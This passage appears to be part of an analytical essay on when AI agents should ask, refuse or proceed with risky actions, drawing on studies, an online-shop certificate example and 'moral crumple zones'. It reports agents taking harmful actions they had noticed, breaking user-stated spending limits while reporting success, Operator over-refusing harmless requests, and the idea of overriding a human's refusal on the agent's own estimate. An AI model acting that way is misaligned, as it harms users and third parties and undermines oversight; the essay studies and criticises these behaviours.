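Prompting the agents to check helped only partly. Asking V4.1-Flash just before the final click whether the action should go ahead lowered harmful confirmations by about 5 percentage points with thinking off and 12 with it on. A general instruction to look for dangers before acting lowered them by about 22 points, but the thinking version still took the harmful action 28% of the time.

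A designer therefore can't assume that an agent with doubts will ask a question or refuse. Before any irreversible step, a separate program could search the agent's written reasoning for a stated danger and pause the agent if it found one. That might catch many of these cases, though it would miss dangers the agent never wrote down. The figures come from fictional websites and generated tasks, and other language models judged whether the reasoning mentioned the danger.

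Two people reviewed a sample of the tasks without knowing which were harmful. In 72 judgements of tasks with an unstated danger, they never chose to carry out the task as given. They would have stopped to ask in 46, refused in 24 and switched to a safe alternative in two. Asking makes sense here because almost anybody can answer "This patient has a pacemaker and the booking is for an MRI scan. Shall I check with the clinic?" Refusing suits cases like the certificate, where even a clear question wouldn't get a useful answer.

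### Lost work and less careful tools

Cautious agents leave more harmless work undone. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at its low effort setting never took the harmful action, but completed only 78.4% of the harmless twins. The later DeepSeek build at high effort completed 93.0% of them and took the harmful action 17.5% of the time.

Which of the two is better depends on how common the dangers are. If a harmful action does 100 times as much harm as a completed task does good, the cautious model does better when more than about one task in 120 contains such a hidden danger. This calculation is too harsh because it counts every stop as a lost task. When Opus 5.5 found that a colleague's guest was pregnant and the spa session was in a hot tub, it asked whether to book anyway, look for another treatment or raise the problem with the colleague. The user could answer in a few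 seconds and get the work finished.

Operator's refusals are harder to defend in this respect. Operator wrongly refused 45% of harmless requests in OpenAI's standard test of ChatGPT, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had deliberately made the first release especially cautious.

People may also respond to refusals by switching to something less careful, as Google feared with its malware warning. Most Claude Code users have turned off at least some approval requests. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted automated review because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. The Claude Code and Gusto examples involve approval requests rather than refusals, but they suggest that people will stop using an agent's safeguards if it gets in their way too often.

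The shop owner could turn off the certificate check by hand, or find an agent that will. Customers might then be worse off than if the first agent had turned it off for one night, because the owner could easily forget to turn it back on. This is a good reason to refuse rarely and to offer a substitute that gets most of the work done. It is a weaker reason to carry out the harmful action, because if agents accepted it, a threat to go elsewhere would be enough to get them to do anything.

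### Risks to oneself and risks to others

The objection that refusing is paternalistic is strongest when the person who wants to take a risk is the one who would bear it. Someone who wants to delete their own photos and understands that deletion is permanent is entitled to do so. The agent should warn them once and then delete the photos. If they haven't understood, the agent should explain but still leave the choice to them.

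By this standard, Operator's refusal to trade shares looks paternalistic, since the money belongs to the user. But OpenAI was also worried that the agent would make mistakes. A user who accepts the risk of a bad investment hasn't accepted the risk that the agent will buy the wrong shares, so refusing because the agent may be incompetent is different from overruling the user's willingness to take risks.

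The shop's customers haven't accepted the risk. They type in their card numbers assuming that the shop protects them. The calculation at the start of this section leaves this out, because it subtracts their losses from the owner's gains as if both belonged to one person. If tonight's sales were worth 500 dollars, the expected gain would be 490 dollars and the expected loss 400, which would favour turning off the check even though the owner would get the gain and the customers would bear most of the loss.

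The owner's willingness to take the risk therefore isn't enough. The agent needs either the customers' consent, which it has no practical way to get, or a rule made with their interests in mind, such as the security terms in the shop's contract with the payment company. Reviewers for Zhou and colleagues took a similar view of tasks in which the person making the request mentioned the danger to somebody else and asked for the booking anyway. In 71 of 72 judgements, they said it would be unacceptable for the agent to go ahead even if it told the user.

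An agent can't refuse everything that puts someone else at risk, because almost any email could embarrass its recipient. The case for refusing grows with the size of the harm and with how surprised the people affected would be to learn what the agent had done.

### A weak yes and a clear no

A risky action should go ahead only if the risk is acceptable and someone with the authority to allow it has done so. The owner's yes gives permission, within the owner's authority, but is no evidence about the risk. A no withdraws that permission, which is enough to stop the action even if it is safe and the owner doesn't understand it.

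An agent that can predict the owner's answer still hasn't received permission, so it shouldn't stop asking just because the answers are uninformative or because it doubts the owner's judgement. It can stop asking when the action needs no permission, or when the owner has already given permission that clearly covers it.

Some agents already ignore limits set by their users. In a control experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the dangers with ordinary limits, such as a spending cap. Even when the user stated the limit, V4.1-Flash broke it in 61.0% of runs with thinking turned off and 38.5% of runs with it turned on. In most of those runs, the agent mentioned the limit in its final message. One agent booked a £120 climbing session against a credit of £105 and reported "a £15 shortfall to sort out". The agents may have thought the budget was negotiable, but that was for the user to decide.

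"The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) proves that a robot that is completely certain what an action is worth should defer only to a perfectly rational person. An agent that trusted its own estimates could use this result to justify overriding a person's refusal.

An agent can be certain and still be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows exactly what a person wants may lack a fact the person has. Suppose the shop owner refuses to let the agent install a new list of trusted signers. The agent is sure the update is routine, but the payment company has just phoned to warn the owner about a fraudulent version.

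A small error in an agent's risk estimate can lead it to wrongly override a refusal. In the earlier payoff example, an action was worth taking if the risk was below 0.99%. Suppose an agent estimates the risk at 0.05%, and the person refuses. At the Claude Code approval rates, the refusal raises the risk to about 0.22%, which is still low enough to go ahead. But if the agent's first estimate was too low by a factor of ten, the risk after the refusal is 2.2%, and the agent should have stopped.

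Making agents doubt themselves more is an imperfect remedy. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the facts. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait for a person but less useful, particularly when it had many actions to choose from. A fixed rule that the agent must stop when a person says no doesn't depend on the agent's estimate. People will sometimes refuse good actions, but the agent can ask again when it has new information. Repeating the same request until someone gives in would ignore the refusal.

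The self-driving car with a toddler on board isn't a counterexample. The car shouldn't stop whenever the child presses a button, because the parents are in charge of the journey, and it should stop if they tell it to. Like the parents, the shop owner is in charge, despite knowing as little about certificates as the toddler does about driving.

A human may also say no when stopping immediately would do damage, for example while the agent is halfway through moving the shop's orders to a new database. The agent should then do only what is needed to leave the orders intact, explain this, and stop.

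### What to tell the user

If the owner insists on turning off the check tonight, the agent could reply:

> I haven't turned off the certificate check, and I won't do it tonight. I can't confirm that the server answering as your payment company is genuine. If it isn't, someone could steal your customers' card details. Card payments are still off, and I haven't changed anything else. Your web engineer or the payment company can settle this in the morning, and I've saved the details they'll need. Until then, would you like me to put up a page that explains the problem and lets customers leave an email address?

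The message covers what the agent refused to do, who could be harmed, what state the shop is in, and who could change the decision. A reply such as "I'm unable to help with that request" would leave out all of this, and the owner might go straight to another tool. The agent also shouldn't pretend that the change is impossible, because an owner who found out otherwise would have less reason to believe the next refusal.

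When an agent refuses, it has to give the true reason. In this case, it is refusing because nobody available can check the connection, so it shouldn't claim to have found an attack. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in Codex by telling the agent that a review that timed out doesn't prove the action was unsafe.

If only the user is at risk, the agent's message can also explain how to go ahead without the agent. If others are at risk, the agent shouldn't offer "do it anyway" as an option. Opus 5.5 made this mistake in the hot tub case when it offered to book the session anyway, although neither the user nor the colleague could accept the risk on the pregnant guest's behalf.

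### Who answers for an uninformed yes

Suppose the agent had asked "Disable certificate verification?", the owner had said yes, and thieves had then stolen the customers' card details. The log would show that a human approved the change, and the owner would probably get the blame.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident with an automated system despite having had little control. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because taking the blame can protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of the paper's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

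The owner could have stopped the change by saying no, but had no way of knowing that no was the better answer. The people who designed the request could have known this, and they chose to ask anyway. Most of the moral responsibility for an uninformed yes therefore belongs to them and to whoever deployed the agent for people with no technical training. The owner's share grows if the agent explained the danger clearly and the owner went ahead regardless. Legal liability is separate, and the shop's contract may put the loss on the owner either way.

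The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes responsibility for the risks of agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, none of which can make agents safe alone (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). That is accurate, but when responsibility is spread this widely, it is tempting to blame only the person recorded as approving the action.

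Hand-offs can add to the problem. When a product makes users leave automated review or click past a certificate warning themselves, the record shows who acted, but the users may understand the danger no better. A fair record would also include what the agent told them, how much risk it had estimated, and whether anyone better qualified was available. In the runs where an agent wrote down the danger, confirmed the booking and reported success, such a record would show that the user never had a chance to object.
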